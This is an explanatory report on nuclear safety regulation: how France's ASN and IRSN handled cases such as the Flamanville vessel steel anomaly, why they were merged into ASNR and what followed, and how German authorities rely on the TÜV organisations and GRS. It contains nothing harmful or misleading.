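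The regulator was still a directorate under government ministers. In January 2006, President Jacques Chirac announced a revival of the nuclear industry and promised an independent authority, which he said would increase public confidence. The law of 13 June 2006 turned the directorate into ASN. Five commissioners led it, each serving a single six-year term. The president of the Republic appointed three, and the presidents of the two houses of parliament appointed one each.

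### From a question to a decision

A typical case began when EDF proposed a repair method, for example, or ten more years of operation for an ageing reactor. ASN could assess the proposal itself or ask IRSN for an opinion. If asked, IRSN's specialists questioned the operator, sometimes for months, and could run their own calculations. Fugit and Piednoir were struck by a phrase from their interviews that sums up this method, that demonstrating safety means confronting doubts. A five-year agreement, last renewed in January 2022, set the terms of IRSN's support, including how soon it should publish its opinions.

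On the most sensitive subjects, ASN also consulted one of seven permanent groups of outside experts. The groups covered reactors, pressure equipment, laboratories and factories, waste, dismantling, transport and radiation protection. ASN's director general appointed the members, who came from universities, inspection firms, expert bodies, civil society, foreign regulators and the operators. A group read the assessment by IRSN or an ASN department, then wrote an opinion that could include recommendations. ASN made the decision and could also consider legal and national security issues.

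Outsiders could compare more of these documents over time. ASN began publishing the permanent groups' papers in 2008. From March 2016, IRSN published the opinions that ASN and other public authorities requested, except those on national defence.

A difficult problem could go through several rounds of expert advice. In October 2021, EDF found unexpected cracks in emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux 1 reactor, and it stopped 12 reactors during 2022 for checks and repairs. ASN asked both IRSN and the permanent group for advice. In July 2022, IRSN used its own computer codes to check EDF's claim that the reactor would stay within its safety limit even if two of the pipes broke completely. IRSN agreed, and ASN approved EDF's inspection strategy that month. In September, IRSN called for closer control of oxygen in the pipes because oxygen may help cracks start and grow. The permanent group said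 the same, and in October it also urged caution about EDF's estimate of how fast the cracks grew. ASN approved an updated inspection plan in March 2023.

At the end of 2022, IRSN had the equivalent of about 1,760 full-time staff, more than three times the 516 at the regulator, ASN. But only a quarter to a third of IRSN's activity concerned reactor safety and the prevention of major accidents. If staff time was divided in the same way, that share was equivalent to roughly 440 to 590 full-time staff, about as many as ASN had in total. IRSN's other work covered subjects such as environmental monitoring, the protection of workers and patients, transport and waste.

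### The carbon-rich steel at Flamanville

Flamanville 3, in Normandy, is a large pressurised water reactor of the EPR design. Its vessel is a steel cylinder closed by a dome at each end, and the upper dome is a removable lid. Areva NP, the manufacturer, forged both domes at its Creusot factory in 2006 and 2007.

A large steel ingot cools unevenly. The top solidifies last and collects extra carbon, so the forge has to cut enough of it away. Areva NP removed too little, which left a carbon-rich zone in the centre of the domes. Carbon makes steel stronger under tension but less tough, so a crack can spread through it more easily. Safety studies for such reactors assume that the vessel never breaks, so they include no backup in case it does.

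Areva NP reported the problem to ASN in late 2014, after testing a similar dome made for an American project. The test measures how much energy a steel sample absorbs when a hammer breaks it. Six samples averaged 52 joules and the lowest absorbed 36, both below the 60 mentioned in French regulations. The carbon-rich zone was about a metre across and reached more than halfway through the steel.

IRSN's *Qualification technique des calottes du couvercle et du corps de la cuve* (2015) supported the institute's first opinion to ASN that April. Areva NP then proposed to show that the domes were tough enough anyway, and ASN accepted the method with conditions after consulting the permanent group on pressure equipment. A vessel can break suddenly only if it has a crack or similar flaw, the steel is not tough enough, and the load is high. Areva NP therefore had to determine the largest flaw its inspections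 could have missed and calculate the worst stress around it. It then had to show that the steel could withstand that stress even after 60 years of operation.

Reactor steel is brittle when cold and becomes tougher as it warms up, and extra carbon raises the temperature at which this happens. If the increase is 30°C, for example, carbon-rich steel at 50°C is only as tough as normal steel at 20°C. Testing the real domes would have destroyed them, so Areva NP cut up three others. The increase ranged from about ten to several tens of degrees, depending on how the analysts calculated it, and Areva NP used the largest value it found by the standard method.

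ASN and IRSN (2017) reviewed the results in a joint report of 15 June. They had first sent draft recommendations to Areva NP, which replied between 31 May and 9 June. EDF promised additional inspections in the same weeks. The reviewers concluded that the steel was tough enough to prevent a sudden break, and IRSN's own calculations did not contradict Areva NP's. But poor manufacturing had weakened the first layer of protection, so the reviewers wanted regular inspections to strengthen the second.

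EDF's proposed inspections were inadequate. On the outer side of the bottom dome, they would find only flaws within 3 degrees of two chosen directions. This covered less than 7% of the possible orientations, and there was no particular reason to expect cracks in those directions. The lid was harder to inspect because many tubes pass through it, and EDF had supplied no technical evidence that it could be inspected adequately.

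The permanent group met on 26 and 27 June, and ASN published its own position in October after a public consultation. The table compares their conclusions with those of the joint report.

| Part | ASN and IRSN reviewers | Permanent group | ASN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom dome | Usable if inspections can find flaws at any angle | Usable; EDF promised such inspections during the meeting | Usable, with such inspections at every full retest of the cooling circuit |
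| Lid | Usable for no more than a few years without adequate inspections | Tough enough; EDF must show within two years that inspections are feasible | Usable only until 31 December 2024 |

The group's opinion, *Avis relatif aux conséquences de l'anomalie de concentration en carbone des calottes* (2017), includes a dissent by two members, Marignac and Autret. They accepted that Areva NP had followed the agreed method, but argued that inspections only check for cracks and do not restore the lost safety margin. They also objected that the companies had finished installing the vessel before studying the steel, and noted that replacing both domes still seemed technically possible.

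The experts judged whether the domes were safe enough to use, but neither the joint report nor the group assessed replacement as an alternative or tested the manufacturer's case against it. The manufacturer, Areva NP, estimated that a new bottom would take 86 months, because workers would have to lift out the vessel and rebuild part of the surrounding structure. It called the consequences disproportionate.

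ASN's *Avis n° 2017-AV-0298 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 10 octobre 2017* (2017) explains that ASN chose the 2024 deadline because a new lid could be ready by then and it knew of nothing that would create a flaw or make one grow quickly in the meantime. ASN also required EDF to test how the steel ages with heat, and Areva NP to confirm the force on the lid if a control rod were ejected from the core.

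ASN (2018) authorised the vessel on these terms in October 2018, when EDF planned to start the reactor in autumn 2019. After further construction delays, ASN (2023) allowed EDF to keep the lid until the first refuelling, expected 15 to 18 months after start-up. This was less operating time than the roughly five years ASN had accepted in 2018, and it spared EDF a separate shutdown. Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026) reported that EDF would stop the reactor for nearly a year from 26 September 2026 and replace the lid then.

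The discovery also led to checks elsewhere. The regulator told an inquiry at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that parts with too much carbon had turned up in 12 other reactors. It had ordered about a dozen reactors to stop within three months for extra inspections.

### Talking to the neighbours

Each French nuclear site has a local information committee of councillors, environmental groups, trade unionists, experts and business representatives. The committees can commission their own studies and environmental measurements, and operators must tell them promptly about incidents. IRSN trained committee members, gave them access to its experts and sometimes worked with them on joint assessments. It formalised its commitment to openness in a public charter in 2009.

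The committees discussed the Flamanville vessel, among other subjects. Their national association, ANCCLI, planned a day-long meeting with ASN and IRSN for 5 July, a week after the permanent group met and five days before the public consultation opened (ANCCLI, 2017). An IRSN expert was to explain Areva NP's method. ASN and IRSN staff would then present the test results and discuss whether the domes that Areva NP had cut up were similar enough to the vessel's own. Residents could question the experts before ASN decided, although the committees had no vote in the decision. Lorino writes that the most active committees had begun to develop some expertise of their own.

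### How separate were they?

ASN did some of its technical work without IRSN. It had its own specialists in pressure equipment, which includes the reactor vessel, and the industry considered some of its decisions in this area severe. It also assessed many research sites, waste facilities and fuel factories without outside help. Of the 40 periodic safety reviews under way in 2023, ASN was handling 74% alone.

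The Flamanville case is weak evidence for the benefits of separation. ASN's pressure equipment department and IRSN wrote the June 2017 report jointly, and it does not distinguish between their views. A reader can compare the report with ASN's decision, but cannot tell whether IRSN would have been stricter on its own. The clearest disagreement on record came from two members of the permanent group.

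Although IRSN was a separate body, its independence was also limited. Five ministries supervised it, whereas ASN was legally independent of the government. From 2016, ASN's president sat on IRSN's board, and ASN gave an opinion on its research programmes. IRSN also had clients other than the regulator, because its legal form, which France uses for public bodies with commercial activities, let it do paid work.

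Lorino, who opposed the later merger of the two bodies, argues that the separation still mattered. Stopping a large reactor costs about 1.2 million euros a day, and the country needs the electricity, so whoever decides is under pressure. Lorino argues that experts in a separate institute could assess the danger more calmly, and that a report was easier to publish when it passed between two organisations. Fugit and Piednoir deny that IRSN was a counterweight to ASN. They say that staff from both bodies worked together on projects every day, and that a gap between an opinion and a decision was not in itself a problem.

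France's Court of Auditors had been less positive about this cooperation, and in 2014 it described relations between the two bodies as difficult and permanently tense. Its audits in 2018 and 2021 noted improvements, but the court did not publish those reports. The energy minister was still quoting the 2014 criticism to parliament in May 2023, when the government wanted to merge IRSN into the regulator.

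## Why did France merge its expert institute into the regulator, and what has followed?

In February 2023 the French government announced that it would dissolve IRSN and move most of its staff into ASN. A year earlier President Emmanuel Macron had promised a new round of reactor building, and the government wanted a safety authority that could handle the extra work. IRSN's unions and the association of local information committees objected. The plan took 15 months and two attempts to get through parliament.

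### Two attempts in parliament

The government first tried to add the merger to a bill already before parliament that would speed up reactor construction. OPECST, parliament's joint office for science and technology, held a hearing on 16 February 2023. The historian Michaël Mangeon told it that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were closely linked to how each country organised nuclear safety, so any reform needed thorough analysis. In March the Assemblée nationale voted to keep the two bodies separate, and the law of 22 June 2023 did not include the merger.

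On 25 April 2023 the Senate's economic affairs committee asked OPECST to study the consequences of a reorganisation. For the study, Fugit and Piednoir questioned the energy minister, visited IRSN's headquarters and watched staff from the different bodies at the Chinon power plant. Their report of 11 July favoured a single authority.

The government drafted a separate bill that autumn. According to its title, as given in the French government's *Étude d'impact* (2023), the new organisation is meant to meet the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. The Senate passed the bill, but in March 2024 a committee of the Assemblée deleted the article creating the new authority, even though Fugit was the committee's rapporteur. The full chamber restored the article. The law dates from 21 May 2024, and the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR) opened on 1 January 2025.

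### What moved where

Two parts of IRSN did not join the new authority. The CEA took over passive dosimetry, which uses badges that record workers' radiation doses for a laboratory to read later. Experts on military nuclear installations went to the armed forces ministry.

Jean-Christophe Niel, IRSN's last director general, described the scale of the move in OPECST's *Audition conjointe de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2024). IRSN had about 1,800 staff, of whom 1,600 would join ASN's 500, leaving roughly 200 for the other two destinations. The state also had to transfer 1,300 contracts and 5,300 items of property, and issue 14 decrees. ASN was absorbing an organisation larger than itself, and only 25 to 30% of IRSN's activity supported ASN. Research took up 40%, and the rest was monitoring and work for other authorities.

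The reform also separated some people who had worked together. Niel said consistency between civil and military safety was one of the things at stake. A service that measures workers' exposure went to the CEA, which runs nuclear installations itself.

### Would one authority be faster?

Supporters of the merger expected far more oversight work. As reasons, Fugit and Armand (2024), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission du développement durable*, list the planned EPR 2 reactors (a successor to the Flamanville design), small reactors from many new companies, requests to run old plants beyond 50 or 60 years, climate change and cyberattacks.

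Supporters of the merger argued that ASN and IRSN spent too much effort on coordination. The two bodies had a five-year agreement with nine framework documents and a separate protocol that set each year's priorities, and their managements met regularly to apply them. Supporters said a single management could set one list of priorities and move people to the most urgent files.

This shows that coordination took work, but not that any licence came late. The Court of Auditors' 2014 criticism covered 2007 to 2012, and Fugit and Armand accept that those early difficulties appear to be over. They also write that the system had coped satisfactorily since 2006 and that the burden of coordination had little effect while France was not expanding nuclear power, so their case rested on expected future problems. Niel, who had run ASN's staff for ten years before moving to IRSN, told OPECST that every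 audit, including parliament's own, had found that the system worked well.

Measuring the delay would require a sample of files and a record of how long each spent with ASN, IRSN and the operator. Fugit and Armand give no such breakdown when they argue for a single set of priorities. Two well-documented cases give reason to doubt that the split between ASN and IRSN was the main bottleneck, though they are far too few to rule out delays elsewhere. In July 2022, IRSN checked EDF's calculations for the cracked pipes at Civaux, and ASN approved EDF's inspection strategy the same month. At Flamanville, ASN authorised the reactor vessel in 2018, and construction problems then delayed the reactor for years.

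The argument for merging was stronger for emergencies, when hours could matter. ASN and IRSN each had a crisis centre with its own organisation and equipment. A single centre would give the government one contact and put the people estimating a radioactive release alongside those recommending evacuation. But the two bodies could perhaps have shared a centre without merging.

### Skills, research and disruption

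Fugit and Armand also argued that the two bodies were competing for the same rare specialists, and that higher pay alone would not solve this because the specialists would still be spread over two employers. In *L'évaluation du système dual en matière de sûreté nucléaire*, a report for the Assemblée's finance committee, Dufour and Rome (2023) argued for keeping both bodies and giving them more staff and money. The merger could help most in subjects where both bodies had teams. It could not create specialists France lacked, and a long reorganisation might lead some to leave. Niel listed recruitment and retention among his main concerns.

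Research was another concern. Niel said that many nuclear regulators pay for research but none carries it out, so ASNR would be unique. A regulator with licence deadlines and a tight budget can postpone an experiment more easily than a decision. Supporters could answer that specialists who do research make better assessments, and that the law made research one of ASNR's tasks.

ASN tried to limit the disruption. Its president, Bernard Doroszczuk, told OPECST that the two bodies' technical departments would at first continue side by side under one general management. Only support functions, such as finance and personnel, would merge at once, and a few dozen of more than 2,000 posts would change. This was a sensible way to keep reviews going with little more than seven months between the law and the opening date, but it delayed most of the promised gains.

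### Does assessment need a separate institute?

Many opponents of the merger mainly wanted to keep assessment separate from decision-making, a separation Lorino defended as a way to protect experts from the pressure on decision-makers.

Fugit and Armand replied that the two activities formed a continuum in daily work. They pointed to the United States, Canada and Japan, where the regulator combines them. The American example only partly supports their argument, because the NRC buys much of its research from laboratories it does not control.

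Their reply describes routine cases well, but the dispute is about the rare case in which the experts' conclusion would be very expensive for the operator or embarrassing for the regulator. IRSN could publish such a conclusion under its own name, and ASN then had to decide in public whether to follow it. In a single authority, the organisation that has to make the decision also publishes the experts' conclusion. The law is meant to address this by regulating how ASNR works internally.

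### Who assesses and who decides inside ASNR

A board of five commissioners leads ASNR, as one did ASN, and its members may not take instructions from the government or anyone else. In January 2025 the board adopted internal rules on how ASNR distinguishes the staff who assess a file from those responsible for the decision, how the two groups work together, and how ASNR publishes the results. The law gave OPECST the right to see the draft rules.

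Suppose EDF wants to keep a slightly cracked pipe in service until the next refuelling. ASNR's *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* lists one directorate for safety expertise and another for nuclear power plants. Specialists in the expertise directorate would assess EDF's evidence, and staff in the power plant directorate would handle the request. On a major issue, ASNR can also consult one of the permanent groups of outside experts, as ASN did. The board takes the most important decisions and publishes them in ASNR's official bulletin. Officials with delegated powers, including the heads of regional offices for local matters, sign the others.

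Expert assessments used to carry the name of a separate institute and now carry ASNR's. The staff who assess and the staff who prepare decisions are in separate departments, but they all work under ASNR's president, who also sits on the board.

Articles 39 to 41 of ASNR's internal rules cover the publication of expert opinions. ASNR says it wants to make the link between its decisions and the assessments behind them easier to follow. Timing matters as much as publication, because outsiders can use an assessment to question the regulator if it appears before the decision, but can only compare the two afterwards if they appear together. IRSN's agreement with ASN had set a timetable for IRSN's opinions. ASNR now controls when both the assessment and the decision are released.

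The law also created an ethics committee. ASNR's president appoints its members for renewable three-year terms and chose seven for the first term. They advise on conflicts of interest, staff who want to move to industry, and the rules for outside experts. They may also examine ethical questions about research, and their annual report is public. These duties do not include settling technical disagreements between experts and managers.

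A scientific council of 8 to 15 outsiders will advise on research strategy, programmes and spending, and may raise research questions on its own initiative. The president appoints its members too, for renewable five-year terms. The permanent groups, which now have a legal basis, check individual files more directly, and ASNR still publishes their opinions. ASNR spent only about €186,000 on other outside advice in 2025.

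### What OPECST asked for, and what it got

Fugit and Piednoir grouped their proposals under eight headings. The table compares seven of these headings with the reform. It omits the other, keeping nuclear safety at its current high level, because the text of a law cannot guarantee that outcome.

| Heading in the 2023 report | Law and internal rules | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the organisation | One authority, one board | Technical departments still awaiting reorganisation in March |
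| Increase resources | ASNR estimates its needs for five years | Draft 2026 budget cut money for operations and investment |
| Preserve independent expertise | Assessment and decision staff distinguished; ethics committee | Rules adopted in January 2025; committee first met in December 2025 |
| Unify crisis management | Both bodies' emergency roles combined | Single crisis centre opened in 2025 |
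| Strengthen research | Research a legal task; scientific council | Council still being formed in March |
| Improve transparency | Expert opinions published; plans for public participation go to a national transparency committee | Publication process in place; plan for public dialogue due in spring |
| Strengthen parliament's role | OPECST receives the draft rules, research programmes, annual report and two reports on the reform | Hearings held from 2024 |

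OPECST got most of the institutions and procedures it wanted. Resources are the clear exception, because the law required an estimate of ASNR's needs but could not oblige later parliaments to fund them.

### Staff and money

ASNR had 2,085 staff on its first day, according to its *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (2025), and 2,126 at the end of 2025, an increase of 2%. A mass departure that left posts empty would have reduced the total. It is unclear whether beginners replaced experienced specialists, because ASNR's staffing summary does not include departures.

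The staff still work under two legal systems. At the end of 2025, 1,607 were employees under ordinary labour law and 495 were public officials, with 24 more on loan from other bodies. The law lets some employees with at least four years' service enter the civil service through special recruitment. When the Assemblée nationale checked in February 2026, 16 of the law's 17 implementing measures had been published or were no longer needed, but the government had not issued the decree for this recruitment. It had given the decree lower priority because ASNR could operate without it.

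Unions and management unanimously signed a timetable for negotiating common working conditions between 2025 and 2027, but the hardest questions about pay and status are still to be negotiated. Unions had asked to speak at OPECST's hearing in November 2024. Pierre Henriet, OPECST's first vice-president, answered that its task was to examine scientific and technological choices, and that other parliamentary committees followed the social issues.

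ASNR was short of money from the start. In November 2024 Doroszczuk estimated that it would need €158.1 million in its first year for operations, investment and grants, and said the government's proposal was €19.4 million short. More than 90% of the operating and investment costs could not be reduced, and a merger brings extra spending in its first year. The government thought ASNR's VAT status might close part of the gap. ASNR then opened without an approved budget, because parliament had not passed one for 2025, and OPECST questioned its president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, about the consequences. The finance law of 14 February 2025 provided €135.3 million for these costs.

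The table gives state funding for ASNR in millions of euros. The 2026 figures come from the budget bill as it stood on 19 December 2025.

| | 2025 budget | 2026 bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 223.7 | 228.8 | +2% |
| Operations, investment and grants | 135.3 | 121.5 | −10% |
| Total | 359.0 | 350.3 | −2% |

The staff limit stayed at 2,025 full-time equivalent posts. The cut in other spending was larger than it looks, because in 2026 ASNR also had to start paying bills previously covered by the finance ministry's budget. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed adding €8.7 million, exactly the difference between the two totals, including €1 million to bring the two sets of employment terms closer together. A Sénat committee wanted to spare ASNR from cutting research. In May 2026 the French government (2026) cancelled another €671,277 of payments, about 0.2% of ASNR's state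 funding.

These figures support the opponents' fear for research better than their fear of a staff exodus. They don't prove that the merger caused the budget pressure, since the government was also cutting elsewhere and IRSN might have faced cuts without the merger. But the merger did change how the work is funded. Operators used to pay about €60 million a year directly to IRSN through a special contribution. The state now collects that money for its general budget, and ASNR has to secure the equivalent in each year's budget.

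The full cost of joining the two systems is harder to establish. Preparations contributed to ASN's €1.3 million shortfall in 2024, and Doroszczuk asked for at least €3.2 million more for staff in 2025, partly to support the change. Those sums exclude the working time spent on payroll, computer systems, contracts and new procedures. IRSN's works council met 21 times in 2024, including 11 extra meetings about the reform.

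### What ASNR says about its first year

In 2026, ASNR published its first annual report since the merger. The board's foreword, *S'adapter à un contexte en évolution* (2026), describes the authority as fully operational. It reports that the technical review of two EPR 2 reactors planned at Penly in Normandy finished early in 2026 and found nothing that would block the project. ASNR had also set out the conditions for running 20 of EDF's reactors for up to 50 years in July 2025, six months before the first of them began its ten-yearly inspection.

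These results are real but are weak evidence that the merger made reviews faster. The board attributes the early position on the 20 reactors to experience with an older series, which ASN and IRSN had reviewed as separate bodies. During most of the work on Penly, the technical departments were organised much as they had been before 2025. A better test would compare later reviews with similar ones from before the merger, separately counting the time ASNR waited for answers from EDF.

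The director general's account, Gupta's *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions*, is more about setting up ASNR. It reports a single crisis centre, a common recruitment policy, a new scientific director and first steps towards joining the computer systems. In June 2025, managers agreed on principles for reorganising the technical departments, and they planned to present the details to staff representatives in spring 2026. Gupta also wants ASNR to control how long reviews take and to match its effort to the risk. Both aims fit the purpose of the reform, but it is not yet clear whether experts will still be able to ask for more time.

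Gupta also wants people to move between ASNR and the companies it oversees, because specialists are rare and such moves spread knowledge. These moves can also create conflicts of interest, which the ethics committee exists to prevent. The committee first met on 11 December 2025. Until then, a single ethics adviser handled staff questions, with 91 cases during the year, including 49 about outside activities and 21 about people's next career steps.

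On transparency, ASNR reports 1.6 million website visitors, 75 news items and 14 press conferences in 2025. It does not say alongside these figures how many expert opinions it published, or how long before or after the related decisions they appeared. That information would show whether the new publication rules have replaced what IRSN did.

ASNR has continued to work with the local committees. It trained members near three power plants, and the committee at Blayais took part in an inspection. *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (2026), a joint statement by ASNR, the transparency committee (HCTISN) and the local committees' national association (ANCCLI), reaffirmed their commitment to openness in June 2026, on the anniversary of the 2006 law. The statement shows that the three bodies still work together, but it does not evaluate the merger.

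### Who has judged the reform?

An amendment in the Assemblée nationale called for ASNR to report to OPECST on the reform by 1 July 2025 and again by 1 July 2026. ASNR writes these reports about itself, and OPECST is not a detached judge either. Piednoir, who co-wrote the 2023 report, was president of OPECST by the November 2024 hearing, where he said that OPECST had inspired every reform of French nuclear safety oversight. When ASNR presented the annual report for 2024 in May 2025, OPECST made clear that the hearing was not specifically about the merger.

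ASNR has asked for a review in 2027 under the IAEA's peer review programme, which should provide a more independent view from foreign regulators. By then the reorganised technical departments may have been working long enough for the reviewers to examine real files.

### The PASTIS test facility

In November 2026 ASNR opened PASTIS, a research facility at Cadarache in southern France that studies passive safety systems. These systems remove decay heat through natural effects such as convection and condensation, and need little or no human action. World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026) reports that the government paid €9 million for the facility through its France 2030 investment programme.

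The facility has two parts. ALCINA is a loop of pipes in which researchers measure how much pressure water loses as it flows, alone or mixed with steam, driven by a pump or by natural circulation. KoKoMo is an enclosure with a cold wall that imitates a small reactor's containment standing in a pool. Steam condenses on the wall, but gases may settle into layers and slow the condensation. The measurements will help improve two French computer codes, CATHARE for normal operation and incidents and ASTEC for severe accidents.

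PASTIS gives ASNR its own laboratory, which the NRC lacks. For NuScale's small reactor, much of the test data came from a facility built for the company's programme. ASNR can choose its own experiments and has kept them general so that they don't depend on one vendor's design. It is also working with EDF's research teams, which saves effort but means the regulator and an applicant may later rely on some of the same data.

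The facility shows that a regulator can run experiments, as supporters of the merger had hoped. But the idea came from IRSN, which studied the reliability of passive systems in 2016 and wanted research in place before companies submitted their designs. It is still unknown whether ASNR would start such a project itself, ten years before it needs the answer and with a shrinking budget for operations and investment.

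## How do German authorities use GRS and the TÜV organisations?

In Germany, state ministries license and inspect nuclear installations. They get most of their technical assessments from the TÜV organisations, private groups that also inspect cars, lifts and boilers. The federal environment ministry, BMUKN, oversees the states and gets much of its own advice from GRS, a non-profit research company that the TÜVs partly own.

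### The states decide, the federation oversees

The states carry out the Atomic Energy Act on behalf of the federation. A state ministry grants licences, supervises plants and is the only authority that may give an operator a binding order. BMUKN checks whether the states act lawfully and sensibly. If it disagrees with a state, it can instruct the state ministry what to decide, but the ministry still issues the decision. According to BMUKN's *Handbuch über die Zusammenarbeit zwischen Bund und Ländern im Atomrecht* (2025), a manual agreed with the states, the two sides nearly always settle their differences first, so BMUKN rarely uses this power.

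The authorities have small staffs. About 40 people in BMUKN's nuclear safety directorate work on Germany's duties under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and about 25 of them are scientists or engineers. BMUKN's *Report by the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2025) estimates that licensing and supervising one nuclear plant takes 30 to 40 people a year, counting state officials and outside experts.

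At federal level, different ministries handle nuclear safety and energy policy. In the states, one ministry may handle both through separate units. In Baden-Württemberg, for example, the ministry that supervises nuclear plants is also responsible for the energy sector.

### Section 20, and who pays

Under Section 20 of the Atomic Energy Act, authorities may call in experts when they license or supervise an installation. Section 19 allows these experts to enter a plant at any time, carry out any examinations their task requires and demand information from the staff. The experts cannot give orders, but their contracts oblige them to report at once anything that calls for official action.

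The law's safety standard makes outside expert help hard to avoid. According to the federal summary *German Atomic Energy Act (Atomgesetz)*, a licence requires precautions based on the latest knowledge in science and technology. Officials therefore have to keep up with research in every relevant field. Lukes (1981) argued that in highly technical areas of law no single person can supply all the knowledge a decision needs, and gave the TÜVs as an example of the organisations that arose as a result.

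The authority chooses and pays the expert. Under section 21, it can then recover the cost from the operator, up to an amount reasonable for the skill and difficulty involved. BMUKN says this prevents operators from influencing the assessment. It does remove the most direct means of influence, because an operator cannot pick a lenient expert or withhold the fee, but the expert still depends on the ministry for future contracts.

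Authorities may also choose experts partly on price. When Baden-Württemberg sought experts in 2017 to help supervise the spent fuel stores at its nuclear plants, it weighted the quality of the proposal at one third and hourly rates and travel costs at two thirds, according to its notice in TED, the EU's journal of public tenders.

BMUKN cannot charge operators for its own oversight. It receives about €65 million a year from the federal budget for safety research, technical studies, advisory commissions and related work.

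### A power increase, step by step

Essential modifications to a nuclear plant require a licence and happen only a few times in the plant's life. BMUKN gives the example of raising a running reactor's thermal output. For smaller changes, the operator proposes a category based on their importance for safety, and the state ministry checks the choice with its expert. In the highest of these categories, work may not start until the ministry consents.

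For the power increase, the operator would send the state ministry a safety analysis report, drawings and other documents. These documents must cover every part of the plant the change affects, including parts the operator does not intend to alter. For instance, a more powerful reactor produces more decay heat after shutdown, so the review would include the emergency cooling pumps.

The ministry would then commission a TÜV to assess the documents. The TÜV's engineers make their own checks and calculations, preferably with different methods and computer codes from the applicant's. This reduces the risk of shared errors, such as those the NRC's codes and a vendor's may both have inherited. The TÜV then reports in writing whether the plant would meet the safety requirements.

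State officials check that the report covers all the relevant subjects and must decide between experts who disagree. The state ministry also tells BMUKN whether it considers the case significant. BMUKN can comment on the draft decision and consult GRS and the Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of unpaid specialists. The state ministry makes the final decision and isn't bound by the TÜV's opinion. The licence costs between €500 and €1 million, plus the experts' fees, and opponents can challenge it in the administrative courts.

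The TÜV's work continues after a licence is granted. One licence from Baden-Württemberg required the operator to notify both the ministry and TÜV SÜD's regional nuclear company in writing before starting work. The operator also had to follow a work plan with marked hold points, where work stops for a check, and test an agreed list of components.

### How boiler inspectors came to assess reactors

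TÜV stands for Technischer Überwachungsverein, or technical inspection association. The first forerunner was founded in Mannheim in 1866, a year after a boiler exploded at a brewery there. Boiler owners set up such associations to employ inspectors, and German states came to accept the inspectors' checks in place of official ones. Later the inspectors also checked other dangerous equipment. Like boilers, a reactor's vessel and pipes hold water or steam under high pressure, so the TÜVs already had some of the necessary skills when Germany began to build nuclear plants.

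TÜV Nord, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland now do most of the nuclear work. They usually have framework agreements with the state ministries. These agreements commit them to certain tasks for the long term and require them to keep enough qualified staff. State officials used to visit each operating plant about once a week, and TÜV experts were there more often.

The TÜVs also earn money from industry, including the kinds of company whose equipment they inspect. Their contracts with the authorities require them to be impartial and independent of the economic interests of the operators they assess. The authority knows the name of each expert who prepares an opinion, and nobody may give these experts technical instructions. TÜV SÜD does its nuclear work in Baden-Württemberg through a separate company. These measures protect individual experts from commercial pressure better than they protect the group,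 which may still seek other business from an energy company that owns a reactor.

### What GRS does

GRS was formed in the mid-1970s from the TÜVs' reactor safety institute in Cologne and a university laboratory in Garching, near Munich. It has been Germany's central expert organisation for nuclear safety since 1977, according to GRS's *Profil 2025* (2025). The federal government owns 46% of it, the TÜVs together own another 46%, and the states of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia own 4% each. About 300 of its roughly 365 employees are specialists in fields such as physics, engineering and geology.

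The table shows who paid for GRS's work in 2024, when its turnover was €48.6 million.

| Client | Share | Million euros |
|---|---|---|
| BMUKN and the federal offices for radiation protection (BfS) and nuclear waste safety (BASE) | 44.1% | 21.4 |
| BMUKN research funding | 31.6% | 15.4 |
| Federal research ministry | 5.0% | 2.4 |
| BGE, the federal waste disposal company | 7.1% | 3.5 |
| Other German clients | 7.7% | 3.7 |
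| Foreign and international clients | 4.5% | 2.2 |

GRS therefore has little commercial reason to please reactor operators, but it depends heavily on one ministry. It also works for both BGE, which is looking for a site for Germany's most radioactive waste, and BASE, which supervises the search. Under the IAEA's advice, GRS should use different people and analyses for each client.

The company's main product for reactor safety is a set of computer codes called AC². One part, ATHLET, calculates how water and steam behave in the cooling system, and an extended version models damage to an overheating core. Another, COCOSYS, models the containment. Together they can simulate an accident from the first fault to the release of radioactive material. More than 50 organisations worldwide use GRS's codes.

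GRS also studies incidents at plants in Germany and abroad. If an incident could happen elsewhere, GRS sends out a notice recommending improvements at German plants. In an emergency, its specialists advise BMUKN from a crisis centre in Cologne. After the Fukushima accident, they wrote more than 200 situation reports for the federal government.

### The German Risk Study

In the late 1970s GRS established probabilistic risk assessment in Germany. The federal research ministry funded its German Risk Study, which applied the approach of the American Reactor Safety Study to Biblis B, a large pressurised water reactor on the Rhine. Phase A appeared in 1979 and estimated about 9 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years, nearly twice the American figure. Small leaks contributed most to the estimate, as they had in the American study.

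Phase B, published in 1989, used more detailed models and accounted for improvements at the plant. It estimated that accidents would overwhelm the safety systems about 2.9 times per 100,000 reactor-years. It also covered measures operators could still take at that point to save the core. For example, if the normal water supply to the steam generators failed, staff could open valves to lower the pressure and then pump in water from another source. With such measures, the estimate for core melts fell to about 0.36 per 100,000 reactor-years.

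The eightfold improvement was a strong reason to prepare emergency measures, and German operators introduced them. But the improvement depended on people doing unfamiliar tasks correctly in a crisis.

Authorities would have had less legal power to demand the new measures if these only reduced a remaining risk that the law tolerated. Wolter (1994), an official at the ministry that supervised reactors in Schleswig-Holstein, concluded that most of the measures counted as preventive action under the Atomic Energy Act. Since 2002 the Act has also required safety reviews every ten years, and GRS notes that power plant operators must include a probabilistic assessment.

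### A small circle of experts

Critics of the German system object that authorities depend on a few organisations whose staff all know one another. They have a good argument, because the TÜVs own almost half of GRS, and GRS may have to judge a TÜV's work when BMUKN asks it to examine a state's decision. However, the governments together hold a majority, and as a non-profit company GRS cannot distribute profits to its owners.

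The Nuclear Safety Standards Commission (KTA), which writes the detailed technical rules, consists mainly of representatives of authorities, expert bodies, operators and manufacturers. The TÜVs therefore help write the standards against which they later assess plants. KTA rules are not legally binding, but authorities use them as a benchmark. The Reactor Safety Commission also draws members from expert organisations and industry, but its statutes require them to give neutral advice, and BMUKN may not instruct them.

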